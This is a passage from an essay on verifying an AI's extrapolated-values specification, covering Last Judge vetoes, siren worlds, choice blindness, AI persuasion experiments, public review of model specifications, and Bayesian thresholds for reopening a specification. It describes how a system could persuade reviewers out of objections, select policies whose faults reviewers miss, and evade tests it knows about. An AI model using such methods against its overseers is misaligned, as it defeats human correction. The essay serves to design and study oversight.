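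Grace doubted that ongoing human oversight would be feasible, because a team might briefly oversee one AI before launch but not trillions of agents that were each faster and smarter than a person. Sampling decisions helps more than her comparison suggests. If a system makes a billion decisions a day and 10,000 reviewers each study ten, they see one decision in 10,000. An error that affects one decision in a million would still reach a reviewer about once every ten days, though recognising it is harder than sampling it.

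### Temptation and the one-bit answer

People who check the outcome may dislike it for bad reasons. Arbital's page describes this as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard. Looking at the output lets builders improve the system, or at least confirm that nothing went horribly wrong, but it also tempts them to override the output, which defeats the purpose of extrapolating.

The one-bit answer limits how much of her own will a judge can impose. She can refuse the future, but she can't approve it on condition that everyone adopts her religion. Someone who could set a hundred yes-or-no policies separately would have up to a hundred bits of influence. Repeated attempts also add influence. Yudkowsky would allow three tries, which he put at 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), but would be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen, or four bits. If 1% of the defensible procedures lead to the future that a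 judge secretly wants, she has a 1% chance of being able to approve it with one look, about 3% with three, and about 95% with 300.

Limiting the judge to approving or refusing fails if she can also explain a refusal, since the programmers could then adjust the procedure to please her. Arbital's page therefore suggests that they should receive no other information after a refusal (a 0). The judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she refuses.

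Because of the secrecy, the programmers would not learn whether the judge saw a world of paperclips or just one without her favourite customs, so they could not debug either problem. The explosives would also bias the check, because a judge who wants to live has a strong reason to approve a doubtful outcome, and more errors would get through. Isolating her in comfort would remove most of that motive but make a leak more likely.

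What the builders learn matters even if nobody intends to cheat. Yudkowsky would advise his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers to surround a Last Judge with safeguards so that they don't find out that everyone ends up an atheist. He would rather they kept imagining that Islam triumphs and felt no temptation to interfere.

Reviewers after adoption would know the most about the outcome and have the most to gain from changing it. Rost describes a European Union mechanism that shows how a channel for reporting errors can fill up with ordinary disagreement. National parliaments may object that a proposed EU law deals with something member states should handle themselves, and if enough of them do so within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal. The threshold was first passed in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The legal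 scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat argued that most of the objections concerned the merits of the policy. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of political support, but did not accept that it had overstepped.

People who oppose grief treatment on religious grounds would have a reason to report every treatment as a malfunction. Their reports could still identify a real error, so a reviewer couldn't simply discard them.

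### A forecaster that doesn't know what matters

Grace saw a deeper problem with ratification. Builders may fear that their values were too subtle to convey to an AI. An oracle that also missed those values could not pick out the parts of the future that the builders would reject. It could show a rising graph of well-being and widows who sleep well, work and enjoy their friends. Unless it knew that people would care, it would not mention that the widows no longer speak of their husbands. Grace concluded that the check works within a narrow range, where the AI doesn't know some details of human values but can still point to the places where the mismatch will show.

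The life stories of randomly chosen people are a partial answer, because the oracle doesn't need to know what matters to pick people at random. If an error shows up in 2% of lives, a hundred stories have an 87% chance of including at least one affected life (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But random selection doesn't determine what each story includes. A biography that covered health, work and friendship could be accurate and still not mention that grief was missing.

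### Outcomes selected to look good

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong used the term *siren worlds* for possible futures that would appeal to any inspector but be terrible to live in. He began with an AI that designs one to deceive people, but if such worlds are possible, someone who searches far enough for the future that looks best may also find one by accident.

Suppose one possible future in a thousand is good and passes inspection, one in a million is a siren world, which is bad but also passes, and all other bad futures fail. A reviewer who accepts the first future that passes has about a 0.1% chance of accepting a siren world. If she instead searches ten million futures for the most attractive one, they will almost certainly include a siren world, and she will choose it if it looks better than every good future. Armstrong therefore preferred limited searches that stop at something good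 enough.

CEV doesn't choose futures for their appearance, so a single review by a Last Judge doesn't select for futures that merely look good. Each further attempt adds a little of that selection, which is another reason to limit the number of attempts to a few. That limit would be harder to keep after adoption. A system that learned which policies the reviewers blocked and kept looking for others they would allow would be selecting for policies whose faults they don't notice, even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

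### People who defended the opposite of what they had said

Besides being limited in what they get to see, reviewers may fail to notice when a policy contradicts their own convictions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions and then asked them to explain those answers.

The researchers approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail and Internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Participants then turned back to the first page to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. As they turned the page, a lightly glued slip with the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard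 and uncovered a new version. Two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning, but the ratings were unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Extreme opinions gave only partial protection, since 31.4% of the reversals went unnoticed even when the person had chosen 1 or 9. People who considered their moral opinions strong did no better than others.

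Those who did notice almost always thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the questionnaire. A reviewer who reacted the same way would correct her own answer without reporting a problem.

This *choice blindness* also occurs outside moral questions. In the first choice blindness experiment, participants explained why they had picked one of two faces as more attractive, sometimes while holding the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) mentions evidence that people can even come to prefer the substituted option.

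The people in the park may still have had moral views. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of the flexibility may be sensible openness about complicated issues. In the kidney study, participants answered afresh each time, and their answers to easy questions hardly ever changed. People may therefore be fairly good at repeating a judgment and much worse at noticing that someone has altered the record of it. That matters after adoption, when a system could tell a widow that default treatment follows from opinions she expressed years ago. Reviewers should write down their own judgment before they hear the system's account of their views, and keep a copy that the system can't change.

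A trained reviewer would be more suspicious than a passer-by filling in a survey, who has no reason to expect a trick. But the reviewer would be reading about matters on which she had never formed an opinion, so she would have less to compare the record with.

### Reviewers whom the system can persuade

If a reviewer objects, the system could try to talk her out of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current AI models change people's minds. In the first of four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders in the four experiments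 included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
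| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned, practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

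The volume of information seems to explain much of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across the groups the number of claims closely predicted the effect.

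The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). These results weaken the test of explaining an outcome and seeing who still objects, because a system may be about as persuasive when it defends a mistake as when it defends a correct outcome.

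They also suggest precautions. Reviewers could limit the system to short, slow messages and have someone check its claims before they read them. Reviewers could also wait before deciding, since the effects fade. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Waiting would help a Last Judge who has one briefing, but it would be less useful for people who talk to the system every day, because each conversation could renew the effect.

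The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, and they had no stake in getting the answer right. A judge deciding the future of humanity would be more careful. But the models were already available in 2025 and 2026, and a system able to carry out CEV would be far more capable.

### What independence can mean in ethics

An independent check doesn't share the inputs, assumptions or causes of the thing it checks. A weather forecaster is easy to check this way, since anyone can compare her forecasts with the weather that follows. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that moral judgment has no similar check. We can find out whether someone is reliable about right and wrong only by comparing her judgments with our own, and we have no separate way to test either. So if the reviewers reject default grief treatment and the extrapolation recommends it, no independent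 source can show which is mistaken, and the reviewers' reliability is as hard to establish as the system's.

Katia Vavova, who has written about whether evolution and disagreement should shake our moral beliefs, argues that we can't be expected to justify those beliefs without using any of them. If we set them all aside, we lose our grounds for trusting our judgment, but we also lose any grounds for thinking it mistaken, because we no longer have any idea what getting it right would involve. A specific doubt requires setting aside only the beliefs it affects and examining them with the rest.

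McGrath could accept this, since using some moral beliefs to examine others does not provide a check that is independent of moral belief. This method is still useful to a reviewer. If she suspects that her attachment to mourning is mere habit, she can set that attachment aside and ask whether the policy respects people's refusals, whether the system was honest about the policy, and who would be harmed if it is wrong. She would still rely on moral beliefs about consent and honesty, but her doubt about mourning gives her no reason to distrust those.

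A check's independence depends on what the checker and the system have in common. Living reviewers don't share the extrapolation's model of minds, its settings or its interpretation of "knew more", so they are well placed to catch mistakes in them. But they share human psychology, and perhaps a culture, with the people whose values were extrapolated. If nearly everyone alive ignores the interests of some group, the reviewers will probably approve of an extrapolation that ignores those interests too.

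Choosing reviewers from different backgrounds makes their errors less correlated. By the formula for correlated answers, a hundred reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are about as informative as two independent ones. Ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between groups, are about as informative as seven. Reviewers should also include people who stand to lose from the policy, because they have a reason to look for faults that others would overlook.

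On the constitutive reading, reviewers need only check whether the system ran the procedure its designers chose. A second team could in principle do this without any moral judgment, but deciding whether anybody should have chosen that procedure would require moral judgment.

### Comparing a written specification with public opinion

AI companies have begun asking the public about the written specifications for their chatbots. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI found that their views largely agreed with its Model Spec, the published specification that Zhang and colleagues tested, and made changes where they did not. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports 80% agreement and participants originally from more than 50 countries.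 It also reports that the update covered guidelines on generating political content.

According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also released the data for other researchers to use.

The survey was part of a longer effort by OpenAI to gather outside feedback on its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) presented a major revision based partly on such feedback. By then, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules, and it wanted much broader public input in future. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

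This is review after adoption, since people were already using the models. Unlike the Last Judge, who can say very little but can stop everything, the public could comment at length but had no veto. The company that wrote the specification decided which disagreements were errors. That protects the document from respondents who want to impose their own wishes, but not from the company's wishes.

Judging a chatbot's reply is much easier than judging an extrapolation. People can read a reply and say whether they like it, but few could assess a policy based on what they would want after fifty years of reflection. A random sample of 1,000 people can also miss those most affected. If one person in a thousand belongs to some group, such as the recently widowed, the sample has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

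An agreement rate of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would agree with a bad rule. Researchers could estimate this by showing some respondents a rule with its meaning reversed, counting how many approve, and explaining the deception afterwards. If 80% approved of the real rules and 20% of the reversed ones, approval would be good evidence that a rule matched people's views. If 60% approved of the reversed rules, approval would raise the odds of a match by only a third.

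## When the signals justify reopening the specification

### Combining alarms and silences

An observer with several signals can combine them by multiplying odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that she gives a specification a 10% chance of containing a serious error, which is odds of 1 to 9. One signal fires in 60% of cases where a specification has a serious error and in 5% of cases where it doesn't. The signal is therefore twelve times as likely to fire if there is an error, so when it fires the odds become 12 to 9, a chance of about 57%. If an independent signal with the same rates also fires, the odds become 144 to 9, or about 94%.

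The signal doesn't fire in 40% of cases where the specification has an error and 95% of cases where it has none. Its failure to fire therefore multiplies the odds of an error by about 0.42, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 4.5%. If a second independent signal doesn't fire either, the probability falls to about 2%. If one signal fires and the other doesn't, the probability is 36%.

Two signals are independent here if, given whether the specification is wrong, an alarm from one doesn't change the chance of an alarm from the other. Two surveys of the same widows would not be independent. If the second always repeats the first, a second alarm leaves the chance of an error at 57%. Most pairs of signals fall between independence and complete repetition. Suppose a newspaper campaign against grief treatment influences both surveys, so that a second alarm follows the first in 80% of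 cases where the specification is wrong and 40% of cases where it is right. The second alarm then only doubles the odds of an error, raising the chance from 57% to 73%.

Repeated surveys that find no errors can also reassure people too much. The 10% chance of an error might consist of 6% for errors that a survey could reveal and 4% for errors that no survey could. The chance of an error would then stay above 4% however many surveys found nothing, and the observer would need a different kind of signal to lower it further.

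### Why nobody knows the rates

The maker of a medical test can learn how often it gives false results by trying it on people whose condition doctors already know. Doing the same for an error signal would require a set of adopted specifications, some known to be right and others known to be wrong. If humanity adopts a specification only once, no such set exists, and creating one would mean adopting faulty specifications on purpose. Kovarik (2024) describes a similar difficulty with the hypothesis that AI might cause human extinction. Unless we are already confident that the hypothesis is false, we shouldn't test it empirically, and even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI.

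A collection would not be enough, because someone would still have to identify the wrong specifications. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that people can check an AI's accuracy and competence against external facts, but can't check CEV's output this way. The paper proposes fixed requirements, including honesty, that hold whatever people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be. An observer could check whether the system told a widow the truth about her treatment, even if no one could check whether the widow would want the treatment after fifty years of reflection. But a lie would not prove that the extrapolation was wrong, since idealized people might approve of some well-meant deception.

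If the signal's false-alarm rate is higher than the observer thinks, the same alarms justify much less confidence that the specification is wrong, even if the signal still fires in 60% of the bad cases.

| How often the signal fires when the specification is right | Chance of an error after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 94% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 18% | 31% |
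| 60% | 10% | 10% |

Only the ratio between the two rates matters for an alarm, so the observer needs only a rough estimate of how many times likelier the alarm is if the specification contains an error than if it doesn't. She could test her signals on old laws that nearly everyone now regards as mistakes, or on copies of the extrapolation in which programmers have planted faults. She would learn little from these tests about kinds of error that nobody has met before, but she can at least do the calculation with both an optimistic and a pessimistic ratio and see whether her decision changes.

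### Why warnings count for more than instructions

A system can also lean towards caution without knowing any rates. In Yudkowsky's original rules, CEV should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Distance, spread and muddle all weaken a wish to prevent something more slowly than a wish to bring it about. Suppose each decade of extrapolation halves the weight of a wish to bring something about but takes only a tenth off the weight of a wish to prevent it. After fifty years, the first wish would keep 3% of its weight and the second 59%.

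According to Yudkowsky, the amount of agreement needed also depends on how much of the future a wish would rule out. A warning against a narrow range of futures needs little consensus and can come from very distant selves, whereas steering humanity into a narrow range needs a lot. "Don't treat anyone who hasn't been asked" excludes only a few policies, while "Treat every bereaved person by default" commits everyone to one. By Yudkowsky's rule, a fairly weak warning from extrapolated people far in the future should be enough to block default treatment.

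This is sensible when a mistaken warning rules out one option among many and a mistaken instruction can't be undone, but less so when doing nothing is dangerous. In an epidemic, a false warning against a vaccine could kill as many people as a false assurance that it was safe.

Warnings also become harder to tell from instructions after adoption. If the system has treated grief by default for twenty years, people who want the treatment to stop could be objecting to an intervention or demanding a change. Designers could settle this beforehand by deciding that treating someone who hasn't asked for it always counts as an intervention, however long the practice has lasted.

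Yudkowsky made the rule optional because it could make the starting procedure hard to revise. He wanted people to compromise when they write rules but not when they decide how to write them, because people who have to compromise on whether to abolish compromise will probably never abolish it. So the rule should apply to policies such as grief treatment but not to proposals for correcting the extrapolation, where it would protect existing errors.

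### What false alarms cost

If observers check four signals every year for twenty years, a sound specification has eighty chances to set off a false alarm. At a rate of 5% each, there is a 98% chance that at least one signal fires. A rule that any alarm reopens the specification would therefore reopen almost every sound one. Requiring several alarms in the same year helps considerably if the signals are independent:

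| Alarms needed in one year, out of four | Chance that a wrong specification meets the requirement | Chance that a right one does | Chance of an error once it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 19% | 37% |
| Two | 82% | 1.4% | 87% |
| Three | 48% | 0.05% | 99% |

Requiring two signals looks like a good compromise, although a sound specification would still have about a 25% chance of meeting the requirement at least once over twenty years.

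The number of people who can order a reopening also matters. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that if several well-meaning agents can each start an initiative alone, and each relies on her own judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should. If ten offices could each reopen a specification, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it necessary, they would reopen a sound specification about 40% of the time. If all ten had to agree, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they would block a necessary reopening equally often. A majority vote makes both errors much less likely, provided that the offices don't all make the same mistake.

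False alarms can also lead people to disable a check, as a careful team does with its off switch in Cederborg's *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* when a rival is about to launch. Suppose there was a 20% chance from the start that the switch was stuck and would fire at any target, and a 10% chance that the target was terrible. A working switch always fires at a terrible target and fires at an acceptable one 5% of the time, and repeating the test never changes the result. Once the switch has fired, the chance that it is stuck rises to 63%, so the team is right that it is probably broken. But the chance that the target is terrible also rises, from 10% to 32%, and disabling the switch doesn't reduce that risk.

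The team could learn more by testing the switch on a target they know to be harmless, because a stuck switch would fire at that too. With a rival about to launch, they might not have time. Cederborg thinks that earlier work on which targets are bad would at least give such a team a chance to look for an alternative, such as an attempt to stop the rival's launch that has serious downsides or is less likely to succeed.

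Something similar happened in aviation in 1997, when Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill near the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport had a system to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a software patch that followed complaints about the system's many false alarms had made it useless, so the controllers had no warning of the descent. The investigators mainly blamed the crew, but *Boeing 747-300*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, lists the agency's inhibition of the system among the contributing causes. The agency's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) adds that its quality assurance for the system was inadequate.

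The complaints may well have been justified, but the patch removed useful warnings along with the false ones. Anyone who makes an error signal less sensitive should then test it on cases where it ought to fire. Air traffic controllers also have an advantage over people who monitor a specification, because when an aircraft lands safely after an alarm, they have good reason to think the alarm was false.

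### How often to try again

Reopening a specification usually leads to a new version, which may set off alarms of its own. Yudkowsky meant his limit of about three attempts for programmers who had not yet launched, and he thought even one failure should make them rethink their whole strategy. A second attempt might start from an idealized generic person, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He called it gerrymandering to search the acceptable solutions for one that suited the programmers especially well.

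Arbital's warning about versions that pass only after a dozen tries gives a different reason for a limit, since so many failures would suggest that something was extremely wrong with the designers' method. To see how quickly this suspicion grows, suppose designers are 90% sure that their method is good. A good method produces a sound specification 80% of the time, and a poor one does so 1% of the time. Their check passes every sound specification and 5% of the flawed ones.

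| Attempt that first passes | Chance that the method is poor | Chance that the specification is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2% |
| Second | 4% | 4% |
| Third | 17% | 15% |
| Twelfth | Almost 100% | 83% |

The check is equally strict every time, but each failure makes it more likely that the designers are using a method that rarely works. If they are, most of the specifications that pass are flawed ones the check missed.

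In this example the designers learn nothing from their failures. If they do learn, they may correct the underlying mistake, or only the particular fault that showed up in the check. The second problem is well known in statistics. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from many yes-or-no features, in data where everything is random. She asks how well each feature predicts the label, keeps those that do better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On the same data, the vote appears to be right 55% of the time if she has asked a tenth as many questions as there are records, and 67% if she has asked as many questions as records. On new data, it would be right half the time.

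*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an upper limit on the chance that an analyst's next conclusion is misleading after she has seen earlier results. If those results can be written in k bits, they can take at most 2ᵏ forms, and the limit grows by a factor of 2ᵏ. If a check passes a flawed specification 1% of the time, choosing among three attempts by their verdicts uses 1.6 bits and raises the limit to 3%. Choosing among twelve uses 3.6 bits and raises it to 12%. If reviewers instead give the designers ten bits of comments, the limit is multiplied by 1,024 and no longer guarantees anything. These are worst cases, so the real risk may be much lower.

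Testing each attempt on different settled cases avoids the problem. Smith calls this data splitting. It makes each test smaller, so with 600 settled cases, the designers could test three attempts on 200 each.

*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a blog post about AI systems that satisfy the wording of a goal in unwanted ways, suggests withholding part of the goal from the AI. If the AI is asked to have hot coffee on someone's desk in five minutes, the designers might withhold the conditions that there are no loud noises and that the number of people in the house stays the same. If its plan meets those conditions anyway, the goal was probably specified well. For grief treatment, they might withhold the condition that widows still talk about their husbands.

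The post warns that designers could easily rework a goal until it passes, which would amount to training on the test. One commenter adds that a failed test should have consequences for the organization, such as removing whoever wrote the goal and starting over. The post also admits that a clever planner that knows about the test will look for ways around it. This is a serious weakness after adoption, when the system may know a lot about how people monitor it.

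### Matching the response to the evidence

Observers who suspect an error can investigate its source, rerun the extrapolation, suspend the policy in question, or reopen the whole specification. Let c be the cost of a response if nothing is wrong and L the harm it prevents if something is. The response is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, where p is the chance of an error, so p has to exceed c / (c + L). With L set at 100 and some guesses about costs, the thresholds are:

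| Response | What people do | Cost if nothing is wrong | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Trace the alarm, check the data and the program | 2 | 2% |
| Rerun | Repeat the extrapolation with other defensible settings, on records from before adoption | 10 | 9% |
| Suspend the affected part | Stop one policy and leave the rest running | 50 | 33% |
| Reopen the whole | Reconsider the settings and terms behind every policy | 300 | 75% |

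Investigating and rerunning are already worthwhile at the initial 10% chance of error, so people should do both routinely, without waiting for an alarm. One alarm like the one in the first example raises the chance to 57%, which justifies suspension. Two independent alarms of that kind justify reopening the specification.

The table assumes that every response prevents the same harm, which overstates the value of investigation, since finding an error doesn't remove it. The thresholds also depend on L. If an uncorrected error would do ten times as much damage, suspension is worthwhile above 5% and reopening above 23%. Designers can lower the threshold for suspension by making suspension less disruptive. In the grief case, they could stop treating people by default but still treat anyone who asks.

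### Four signals in the grief case

An observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that treating grief by default is an error. She collects all four kinds of signal and estimates how likely each result would be if the policy were wrong and if it were right.

| Observation | If wrong | If right | Odds multiplied by | Chance of an error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few treated widows report regret | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
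| Reruns disagree about how long to wait | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 21% |
| Most people object to the policy | | | 1.5 | 28% |
| The meaning of "refuse" has drifted | 60% | 5% | 12 | 83% |

The survey is weak evidence, since the treatment could have removed the regret along with the grief. Reruns of the extrapolation recommend waiting either two months or eight, depending on whom the extrapolated widows hear from first. This is moderate evidence of an error in the specification, because the right waiting time may be an open question.

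The public's objection would triple the odds if it were independent evidence. But many of the objectors learned what mourning is like from the same people whose testimony split the reruns, so she counts it at half that strength. If she had counted it in full, the chance would have reached 44%, and she would have suspended the policy on evidence she had partly counted twice.

The settled cases then show that 20 of the 200 verdicts have changed. In nearly all of these, the system now treats silence as agreement where it used to ask again, and it has no record of a decision to change. The chance of an error rises to 83%, so she suspends the default. The system still treats people who ask for treatment but leaves alone those who don't reply.

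The 83% is the chance that the grief policy is wrong, not that the whole specification is faulty. The drift may affect only the rules about grief, or it may affect how the system interprets agreement everywhere. If she thinks these are equally likely, the chance of a general fault is about 41%, too low to justify reopening the whole specification. She should next look at other policies where silence could be taken as agreement, such as organ donation. If the system has started treating silence as agreement there too, a general fault becomes much more likely and reopening is probably justified. If it hasn't, the designers can correct only the rules about grief.

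On the constitutive reading, she might ignore the disagreement between reruns, because changing the settings changes the question. She might also doubt how well public objections predict a faithful run. Based on the regret survey and the settled cases alone, the chance of an error would still be 56%, which is enough to suspend the default as long as "refuse" had a definite meaning when people adopted the rule.

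If she had started with the file of settled cases, that one alarm would have raised her estimate to 57%, and she could have suspended the default sooner. Once the designers have corrected the rules, they should test the new version on settled cases they didn't use to find the fault, and count that version as their second attempt.
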